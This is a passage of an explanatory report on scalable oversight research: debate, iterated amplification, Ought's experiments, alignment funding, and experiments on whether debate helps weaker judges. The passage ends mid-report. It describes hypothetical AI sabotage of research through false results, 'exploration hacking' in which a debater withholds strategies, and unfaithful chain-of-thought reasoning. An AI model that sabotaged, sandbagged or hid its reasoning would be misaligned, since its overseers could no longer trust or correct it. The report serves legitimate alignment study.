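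The sketch describes a hypothetical system, slightly better than people at AI research, that an AI company uses internally and that might sabotage the research by reporting false results. One copy discusses plans with the developers but cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the data centre. They ask it only conceptual and empirical questions, not ones that require value judgements.

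The first claim is that training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as possible, meaning it has reached an approximate global equilibrium in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy. A developer would support this with a proof that such players exist and need only a realistic amount of computation, and with evidence that further training has stopped helping, but neither is enough. It is uncertain whether ordinary training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time, partly because a model may know things by rule of thumb that would take an enormous argument to justify step by step.

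A model might also avoid a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it. To test for this, developers could freeze one debater and keep training the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. Developers could also use a trusted model to estimate how much a debater should gain by trying more options. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and call this a major gap.

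The second claim is that good play means correct answers, apart from a small share of errors. Developers can't confirm this by checking the answers, because debate is meant for questions whose answers they can't check. The sketch instead compares the system with an imaginary process, M, that writes out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every branch. M would take far too much computation to run. Developers need to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that answers this close to M's are still mostly true.

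Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the match with M, and for this the sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a month later. The truth of M's answers raises separate doubts:

- Some true claims may not have a step-by-step argument. A researcher's sense of which project is promising comes from experience and may be hard to defend this way.
- A false claim could win if a debater uses a word in one sense in one branch and another sense elsewhere, and each judge sees only one branch. Cross-examination blocks this trick, but prover-estimator debate does not.
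- Judges must not be wrong in consistent ways. Random mistakes should wash out over training, but biases would not. The model that imitates the judges must also report their views faithfully.
- The arguments must be stable, as prover-estimator debate requires. The sketch leaves the space for evidence on this empty.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts. Trial debates in mathematics, where the right answer is known, could show how often judges err, but judges may behave differently on questions nobody can check.

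The third claim is that the system stays honest once in use. To support this, the developers would keep training it, using debates to evaluate every answer and action and regularly retraining the model on the results. The research paper would get a stricter check. A version of the model trained to find faults would debate the paper several times, and the developers would use it only if it passed every time. Buhl and colleagues concede that claims that are each true but misleading together might still get through.

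The fourth claim is that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. Because nobody can tell where the judges fail, the sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as it could be. The setting must therefore be one where no small group of decisions can do much damage. If the worst single decision does r damage and the system makes k decisions between retrainings, r × k has to be small compared with everything at stake. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than r × k × √T, so a hundred times as many decisions would raise that limit only tenfold.

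This argument would not cover a system that could cause a catastrophe with one action, because retraining would come too late. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for the narrow setting. Solving the exploration problem would be useful even if debate failed, because any method that relies on training a model to earn a reward has to show that the model is really trying to earn it.

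### Paying for the work

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had put roughly $12 million into technical alignment and oversight the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Anthropic was among the fund's first backers. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

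The fund spent less than £27 million on debate, and probably much less. Many of the alignment questions UK AISI offered applicants were about scalable oversight and debate. It said this was because its staff and collaborators had worked on those topics, not because it thought them more important, and it invited proposals on anything else relevant. None of the three projects it chose to illustrate the range is about debate. One deals with economic theory and another with making the results of training more predictable. The third, LawZero's Scientist AI, comes closest. One of its components proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and both write in ordinary language so that people can follow.

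OpenAI contributed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explained the contribution by saying that companies like it are well placed to do research that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, but have no such advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI also wanted to support research that would still be useful if the currently favoured methods stop working on more capable systems. The announcement listed complexity theory and game theory among the fund's subjects but did not mention debate. OpenAI had no say in which projects won.

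The grant shows that OpenAI's leaders in 2026 thought this type of work was worth some money, but not that they wanted to return to debate. Still, OpenAI was now paying into a fund run by an institute whose chief scientist had devised debate while working at OpenAI.

In February 2026, DSIT promised in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

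### Irving moves again

Irving announced in 2026 that he was leaving UK AISI, for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. He would stay on as an adviser. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the institute's alignment team had joined Timaeus, a start-up working on alignment theory, to form an organisation called Sequent. Irving renamed it Resolution about two weeks after the launch because a friend's company was already called Sequent.

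The founding team includes Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts from the alignment team, and Resolution expected more of their colleagues to join. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its founders decided against joining an AI company because they thought safety research in the companies had narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and they wanted to be free to speak out if their own work found only obstacles.

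Debate has a smaller place in this plan than in the safety case. The founders know of no single approach that is highly likely to work, so they intend to pursue several. Debate belongs to one area, scalable oversight, alongside amplification and Scientist AI. Other areas include learning theory, game theory and the study of what models know. The founders hope these areas will fill one another's gaps. Their main example concerns the first claim of the safety case, since an honest equilibrium is useless if practical training can't reach it. Timaeus's research into how neural networks learn could help show whether training can reach it.

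The project has far more money than debate research ever had. In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Of this, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Pirate Wires (2026) quoted the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is about 13 times what the same funder spent on all technical alignment work in 2024, though it may have to last several years and pay for much besides debate.

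UK AISI is now in a situation similar to OpenAI's at the start of 2021. It has lost the scientist who devised debate and some of his colleagues on that work, and it has a new director, Henry de Zoete, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). But the institute has already published its list of open problems in debate, and Google DeepMind also has researchers working on the method, so a halt at UK AISI would do less damage than OpenAI's did.

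## What became of iterated amplification

When the departures from OpenAI began in December 2020, amplification looked at least as healthy as debate. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) came out that month, and many of its proposals built on amplification's basic framework. OpenAI published its largest test of amplification in September 2021, eight months after Christiano left. But no lab or institute went on to adopt amplification the way DeepMind and UK AISI adopted debate.

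### Summarising a novel nobody has read

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes a method that let people judge summaries of books they hadn't read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated that collecting training data from people who had to read each book first would cost over 50 times as much per example. Leike and Christiano managed the team.

The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but the GPT-3 models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A simple program therefore cut each book into chunks for the model to summarise. The program then joined consecutive summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised those, until a single summary covered the book. The program also showed the model summaries of earlier passages to help it follow the story.

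Training began with the chunks. People wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the team used the comparisons for RLHF. Once the chunk summaries looked good enough, the same people moved up a layer and wrote or compared summaries of the model's chunk summaries. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, so they didn't need to know the rest of the book.

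| Part of amplification | What the book project did |
|---|---|
| A person answers with help from copies of the model | People judged long sections using the model's summaries of the parts |
| A model learns to split the question | A fixed program cut up the text |
| The model learns to imitate the combined answer | The model imitated people's summaries first, then trained mostly on their comparisons |
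| The model learns to answer the whole question alone | Nothing equivalent |
| The process repeats with the improved model | Training moved up from the chunks to the layers above |

For the final test, the team paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best large model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events.

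The results for the upper layers were the most discouraging for amplification. Training on the opening chunks and the first summary above them worked about as well as training on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on the whole tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suspected that mistakes at the bottom accumulate on the way up, and that each round of training changes the summaries the next layer works from. They had also chosen the order of training as they went, so a better order might have helped.

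Splitting the text caused its own errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the model would miss a love affair or grudge that builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary. Letting a model learn where to split might fix the first kind of error, but they doubted it would fix the second.

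They described their method for the book project as a specific case of iterated amplification, but added that it could equally count as recursive reward modelling, since the lower summaries help people evaluate the higher ones. A year later OpenAI named recursive reward modelling, a term Leike had brought with him, as its main direction.

### Ought's experiments with people

The 2018 amplification experiments had left open whether people can split real questions into parts. A non-profit called Ought set out to test this. Christiano gave it money and later joined its board, and Barnes and Ouyang commented on its experiments. Ought studied what it called factored cognition, in which many people each think through a small piece of a problem without seeing the whole.

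An early trial used a chain of people rather than a tree. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes 103 programmers working on mathematical programming puzzles in autumn 2018. Each had ten minutes before handing notes and code to someone new. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The group started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. In the longest chain, 41 people passed along a program with a mistake in a single line that nobody found. One player recalled that they sometimes spent a whole turn just reading what earlier players had tried. The organisers thought the relay was probably less efficient than working alone, but the players were inexperienced and there was no proper comparison.

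Ought then tried trees, in which a participant splits a task, hands the parts to others and combines their answers, as in amplification. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives two reasons. Where experts or models can already produce good answers, people only need to tell which answers are good, and checking is often easier than solving. Judgements can also be used to train a model, because they rank its attempts, while a worked example shows only one good way to do the task.

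Another reason was the size of the trees, since any interesting task needed an enormous one. Ought could shrink the tree by letting an expert answer for whole branches and having people work only on the branches that an adversary picked as likely to fail. But Ought wrote that this was already close to having people evaluate expert answers.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was right about a music review. Both experts could read the whole review, and one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, each of which became a new contest with a new judge. These trees of questions grew too large as well. One took more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people without reaching an answer. To fix this, Ought had the two experts agree on a single path to explore and drop the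 rest. Debate has always worked this way, so Ought, which was testing amplification's central assumption, had moved most of the way to debate for practical reasons.

Ought (2020) reported a more controlled experiment the following January. One reader of a film review wrote a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with quotations, or with smaller claims each backed by quotations. Another reader added quotations against it. Judges saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims.

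| What the judges had to go on | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, smaller claims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's performance, because Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the data, separately for each row. With other cut-offs for the largest trees, the share of accepted claims that were true fell to 60%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought could not say whether the larger trees did better than the smaller ones, and amplification depends on trees improving as they grow.

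Some flaws were hard to show in a short quotation. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations supporting it called them "rich kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were adults, but no single line showed this.

Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only comment came from Wei Dai, a longtime participant in alignment discussions, who wrote that the experiments did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the final update. Ought had said it hoped to reach trees five layers deep and claims about whole collections of books, but it had ended this line of experiments in late 2019.

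### Decomposition becomes a product

Ought turned to Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant that searches scientific papers and extracts information from them. Ought still split tasks into small pieces, with language models doing each piece. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought's staff built such systems. A developer writes a simple chain of steps, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, finds the step that fails, and splits or rewrites it.

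One task was to identify the placebo used in a medical trial. The first version of the system found the relevant section and took the answer from it. A developer could refine this by having the model list the experiments in the paper and then check whether each used a placebo. Accuracy on papers held back for testing rose from 25% to 65%. It rose from 53% to 70% on a question about whether patients had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers.

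The name resembles iterated amplification, but in each round a person edits a program to improve it, and the model doesn't train on the results. The developers also always had the right answers, whereas amplification was meant to work without them. They hoped that AI would eventually take over the splitting and that the result would stay easy to inspect, because people could read every step.

They did not expect this to happen by default. They wrote that splitting tasks was ahead in 2023 because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one go. Without better tools for splitting, they expected training on final results to overtake it by a wide margin.

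Ought left the field that September. Ought (2023) announced that it had sold its intellectual property to Elicit, now a separate public benefit corporation, and that most of its staff had moved there. It expected to do very little for the next few years, though it may start work again if Elicit makes enough money. Three board members with no stake in the new company, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Christiano, decided on the sale. Elicit said at the time that more than 200,000 researchers used its product every month.

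### What splitting buys, and what it costs

Anthropic tested a different benefit of decomposition. A language model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The model may follow a hint in the question without mentioning it, or write out steps and then ignore them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether splitting a question into parts reduces this problem.

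The study compared three ways of prompting a model from the Claude family on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. With chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text. With factored decomposition, a fresh copy of the model answered each sub-question without seeing the original question, and the model then combined the answers. Factored decomposition is close to the amplify step of iterated amplification, with a model in the person's place.

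| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after researchers put mistakes into the reasoning | Change in accuracy when the prompt pointed to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

A model that uses its written reasoning should change its answer when someone corrupts that reasoning, so a high number in the third column is good. Factored decomposition did best on both tests of faithfulness, probably because a copy of the model that never sees the misleading hint can't follow it, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. Splitting the question within one text kept nearly all the accuracy but made the model more vulnerable to hints than ordinary chain of thought did.

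Isolation misled the model about *Pride and Prejudice* but protects it here, so a designer can't simply give every copy the full context. The four-point loss in accuracy is a reason not to split the question for a company that wants the most accurate answer, but a supervisor who wants to check how a model reached its answer may accept it. The study did not train a model on the combined answers, so it can't show whether the benefit would remain after amplification's distil step.

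### Christiano's turn to theory

Christiano was well placed to continue work on amplification elsewhere, but by the time he left OpenAI he had become more interested in its limits. The main limit he and Barnes had published was amplification's version of the obfuscated arguments problem.

Christiano raised a more general concern in 2021, when a reader asked which important ideas still lacked a good public explanation. His favourite was "epistemic competitiveness", roughly whether the people overseeing an AI system can draw on everything it knows. He also listed questions about what people can verify and how "alien" the knowledge of machine-learning systems will be. Amplification relies on a person and many copies of a model working out, in small steps, whatever a model trained directly on results would know. If some of that knowledge is a pattern in data that no one can set out in steps,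 they will fall short however many copies there are.

He also doubted that exact imitation was practical. He was discussing other researchers' learning theory, but the distillation step in his own method, amplification, also depends on imitation, and small errors could grow with each repetition.

He started the Alignment Research Center alone, working on theory. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that "really looks on paper like it should just work" at about 50%, and thought most of his peers considered success unlikely. The centre became best known for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Amplification was meant to avoid this problem by building up the supervisors' knowledge alongside the model's.

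### The name and the technique in 2026

In August 2022 Ought's staff were not sure whether anyone outside Elicit was still researching factored cognition, though they could name a few interested people at NYU, OpenAI and DeepMind. Recent work on scalable oversight mostly treats amplification as a past method. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate, prover-verifier games, self-critique and a method called market making as proposed techniques, but not amplification. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) cites amplification as an earlier method for tasks that split easily and contrasts it with a new method for tasks that don't. Resolution, Irving's new organisation, includes amplification among the approaches it may pursue, but no research group seems to have published work developing it under that name in 2025 or 2026.

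Researchers are now actively studying models that hand parts of a task to copies of themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a model that uses code to search a very long text, split it up and call itself on the pieces. The model handled inputs more than ten times longer than it could read at once. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training a 27-billion-parameter model to work this way. After training, its average score was 12.4 points higher and it delegated more often.

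These systems look like amplification, but there is little reason to think they descend from it. Wu and colleagues traced task decomposition in machine learning back to papers from 1992 and 1993, and by 2023 Reppert and colleagues could list dozens of recent systems that split questions, including one by Khattab. Many of them came from research on question answering, where researchers split questions to get better scores.

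Zhang and colleagues also had different goals from amplification. They wanted to process longer inputs and get better answers. In amplification, a person's judgement is supposed to pass up through every round, and training aims at a model that can give the whole team's answer alone. A recursive language model has no person in that role. The 2026 model learned to delegate, partly from examples that another model had helped to produce, and training made it rely on its copies more.

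### Why nobody else took it up

Amplification's lack of a champion explains part of the difference. Irving kept working on debate wherever he went, and at DeepMind he had a co-author who continued after he left, while Christiano chose another problem. But the departures can't be the whole cause. Ought had staff, donors and purpose-built software for testing amplification's main assumption, and it moved away from splitting tasks in 2019, nearly two years before Christiano left OpenAI.

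Ordinary practice also absorbed amplification in part. Splitting a job among copies of a model is now common, so researchers who work on it no longer need the name. The part that spread makes models more capable, but it came without the repeated training that was meant to give a reliable signal on questions no one can judge.

Technical limits probably account for more of the contrast with debate. Obfuscated arguments threaten both methods, so they can't explain it, but the work of filling in the tree can. Amplification needs good answers throughout the tree, while a debate follows one path and relies on the opponent to choose it well. Ought ran into this problem with human participants, and Wu and colleagues had trouble improving the upper layers with GPT-3. This evidence is limited to small experiments with inexperienced participants and one project with a 2020 model. Language models could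 now fill in trees that took Ought's participants months, and some can read a whole novel at once, which Wu and colleagues would have needed for the distil step they left out. No one is known to have repeated either project with these newer models.

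## Whether debate helps a weaker judge

Unlike amplification, debate has had a series of new experiments. Since 2022, researchers outside OpenAI have had people and weaker AI models judge debates between more capable debaters, and measured how often the judges pick the right answer. Most of these experiments involve no training, but they matter for it because rewarding debaters for winning can teach honesty only if honest debaters tend to win.

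### What researchers compare debate with

Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the usual way to test debate anyway, called sandwiching. Experimenters pick questions that experts can answer and the judge can't, and see whether debate brings the judge up to the experts' level. If it does, experts who use debate might reach correct answers that they could not reach alone.

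A judge's score means little without a comparison. The simplest is with the same judge answering alone. The most common is with consultancy, which Michael and his colleagues at NYU introduced in 2023. In consultancy, the judge hears only one AI system, and the experimenters assign it the right answer to defend half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael treats consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the person giving feedback can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

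Assigning the consultant's side at random makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. Suppose a model would answer 75% of questions correctly on its own, and the judge believes whatever the consultant says. The judge will be right 75% of the time when the consultant chooses its side, but only 50% of the time when its side is chosen by coin toss. Researchers call the version in which the consultant chooses "open consultancy", and it is harder for debate to beat.

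### Stories the judge has not read

The early experiments all used QuALITY, NYU's set of questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and her colleagues had people debate the answers before human judges, with one turn per side in one study and two in the other. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy. The debates may have been too short to help.

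Michael's group then hired half of NYU's competitive debate team. The debaters had read stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words and could show certified quotations to judges who had not read them. The judges were significantly more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. But according to Kenton and colleagues, debate no longer helped when GPT-4 replaced the students.

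Within months, models were good enough to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate hard QuALITY questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Each debate lasted three rounds and 900 words in total. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judge knew to trust only those. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a trial period, and gathered more than a thousand hours of their judging.

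| What the judge had | Model judges: right answers | Human judges: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate from an earlier study) |

Both human and model judges were most accurate with debate. People chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, and the debate figure was close to the estimated error rate for people who read the whole story. That estimate is probably low, because Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly.

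They also ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying strength, which tested the 2018 claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debaters defending the right answer were more persuasive than those defending the wrong one, and the advantage grew with the debater's skill. Judges therefore became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, whereas more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often. Michael praised this work but thought the comparison between debate and consultancy was flawed, because the model judge had sided with the consultant about 90% of the time and a more sceptical judge might have resisted. His group later found that stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts with a judge trained to be better calibrated.

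### When the judge can see everything

Khan and colleagues had studied one kind of question, and Kenton's group at Google DeepMind tested whether their result held for other kinds. Kenton's group used nine sets of 128 questions, each with two possible answers, and made about five million calls to language models. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In five sets on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. The ninth set included images, which the judge could also see. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

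Debate did better than consultancy on every set. Compared with a judge answering alone, it gave a clear gain only on the sets where the article was hidden from the judge. On the others the gain was small or absent, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. A judge who read the article did better than one who read a debate about it.

In hidden-information experiments, the judge must choose between two answers about a story it has not read. Model judges could only guess when working alone, and scored 48%. The debaters know where to find a genuine quotation that can settle the question, and the judge needs no special skill to understand it. By Khan and colleagues' figures, debate closed a little over 60% of the gap between guessing and reading the whole story.

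When the judge can see the full question and all the relevant facts, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning. Mathematics also has nothing quite like a verified quotation, since a debater's claim about a proof is more reasoning for the judge to assess. Michael's and Khan's experiments therefore mixed two benefits, finding evidence and checking an argument, and seem to have measured mostly the first.

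The hidden-information result still has some value, since a real expert often holds documents or data that a supervisor has never seen. But Kenton and colleagues expect the long-run gap between people and superhuman systems to include reasoning, creativity and knowledge as well as access to texts. They also suggested a more hopeful explanation for their weak results. Developers tune models to answer questions directly, so the models may have had little practice at judging debates, and training them for it might help.

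One part of the study favoured debate more clearly. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose its own answer, judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Using those verdicts as training rewards would reinforce the model's mistakes. The researchers then tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chose and an opponent attacks it. Compared with consultancy, judges were slightly worse at accepting right answers and much better at rejecting wrong ones.

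### Better critics than judges

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) of Palaestra Research looked for the conditions under which debate does help a judge who can see everything. The tasks were hard programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a computer can check. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree. Both then argued their case before a weaker model from the same developer, which judged the solution right or wrong. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

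They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Accuracy can overstate the skill of a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are right, such a judge is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378. A June 2026 rewrite of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the group's post about the study, added three sets of results on mathematics.

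| Task | Debater and judge | Judge sees the solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
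| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

In the original study, debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 points, and made no difference in the other two. With mathematics included, it won in five cases out of eight. In one of those five, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics did no better with a debate than with the bare solution, so debate seems to have won only because consultancy misled the judge. The size of the gains also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the larger Qwen models on code fell from 14 points to 7.3.

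Where debate helped in the original study, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. This helps training more than stopping them from rejecting correct ones, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces bad reasoning, while failing to reward a correct one only slows learning.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings and found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed, so that advantage alone wasn't enough. The judge also had to check what the critic said. When judges in the three successful pairings reached the right verdict after reading a debate, they had done their own checking at least 90% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 82% of the time under consultancy but only 31%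 once a critic joined.

Elasky and colleagues gave an example of each outcome in an earlier version of their post. One problem asked for a tree (a branching network) with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. An unaided judge tried the sample cases and approved it. The critic pointed out that with three points the total can't be 3, because the minimum is 5. The judge checked this itself and rejected the program. In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly included a special rule for zero in the program, and dismissed the objection.

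A correct objection is therefore no use to a judge who doesn't test it, and even the successful judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. In those pairings the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. The rewritten post reports that the larger Qwen judge recognised 87.5% of the relevant cases when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. Some of that drop is probably because critics fail more often on harder questions, but the researchers suspected that much of the judges' success was rubber-stamping.

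A reader of the post questioned the use of macro-F1, which could favour debate just because debate makes judges less agreeable. If half the solutions are right, a judge who guesses at random is right half the time however many it approves, but its macro-F1 is 0.50 if it approves half of them and about 0.40 if it approves 90%. Elasky and colleagues replied that for the larger Qwen models on code, this effect could explain only about one point of a 14-point gap. They also reported plain accuracy, on which debate's advantage was about 11 points in both logic pairings, 7.6 points for the larger Qwen models on code, and 2.5 to 5 points in the two successful mathematics pairings.

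The same reader's other objection, that the study did not test adversarial debate, is harder to answer. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had instructed or trained it to mislead the judge. The reader thought this tested a grader with extra help, whereas debate is meant to cope with a system that is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version was collaborative and said they wanted to test both collaborative and adversarial versions under training. Their results support having one model check another's work, at least when the checker is honest.

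They also found that a judge who read only the solution and the critic's first message did as well as one who read the whole exchange. A single critique resembles what OpenAI kept after 2022, so the result suggests that the company gave up little by dropping the back-and-forth when the aim is only to label answers. The result is much weaker evidence about a trained opponent that has learned to hide its errors, since the later rounds are meant to expose them.

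### Judges who already hold a view

In most of these experiments the judge began with no stake in the question, but people who supervise AI systems will often have opinions already. In 2025, Salman Rahman and his colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change judge debates on disputed claims on both topics. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rahman's team also gave model judges personas that mirrored the people's beliefs. Those models judged more accurately than either the people or models without a persona, and debate did better than consultancy.

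In a related study, Carro's group had four models debate moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. These have no right answer, so the researchers could measure only persuasion. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already seemed to believe, which is mildly encouraging for debate. When they could choose a side, though, they tended to pick the one that matched the judge's described personality. The judge also favoured the second debater when that debater could read the first one's argument before answering.

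The largest experiment on judges' beliefs came from the same group in October 2026, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten subjects in science and technology that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners. Someone who believes that such planes never existed will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research. They recruited 507 English speakers online and arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, in three turns of at most 100 words each.

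People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the debates took people from below chance to only slightly above it. The two groups also started ten points apart, and some of the debate group's gain may be a recovery from a starting score that was low by chance. The 507 participants were spread over five versions of the experiment, so each comparison rests on roughly a hundred people.

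The researchers put the same debates to eight AI models. Six of them are shown here, without any beliefs imposed on them.

| Model judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Apart from Gemma-3-4B, the models in the table judged better than the people, mostly because they seem to have already known the facts, which left the debate with little to add. To remove that advantage, the researchers instructed each model to hold a true or a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it held the true belief and less accurate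 when it held the false one. This could be obstinacy, but the instructions told each model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, and Claude may have followed the first instruction rather than the second.

Carro's group also tested Voudouris's proposal, made at UK AISI, to have several people judge each debate. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% for small groups of people who voted, with each vote weighted by the voter's confidence. Discussing the debate before voting did not raise it further. Larger panels of model judges did not help. In panels of copies of the same model, members in a correct minority of three gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those in a wrong minority. In panels of different models, wrong minorities gave up their answer more often than correct ones. The same-model result supports Voudouris's warning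 that judges with a shared bias can make an error worse.

### How the gap between debater and judge matters

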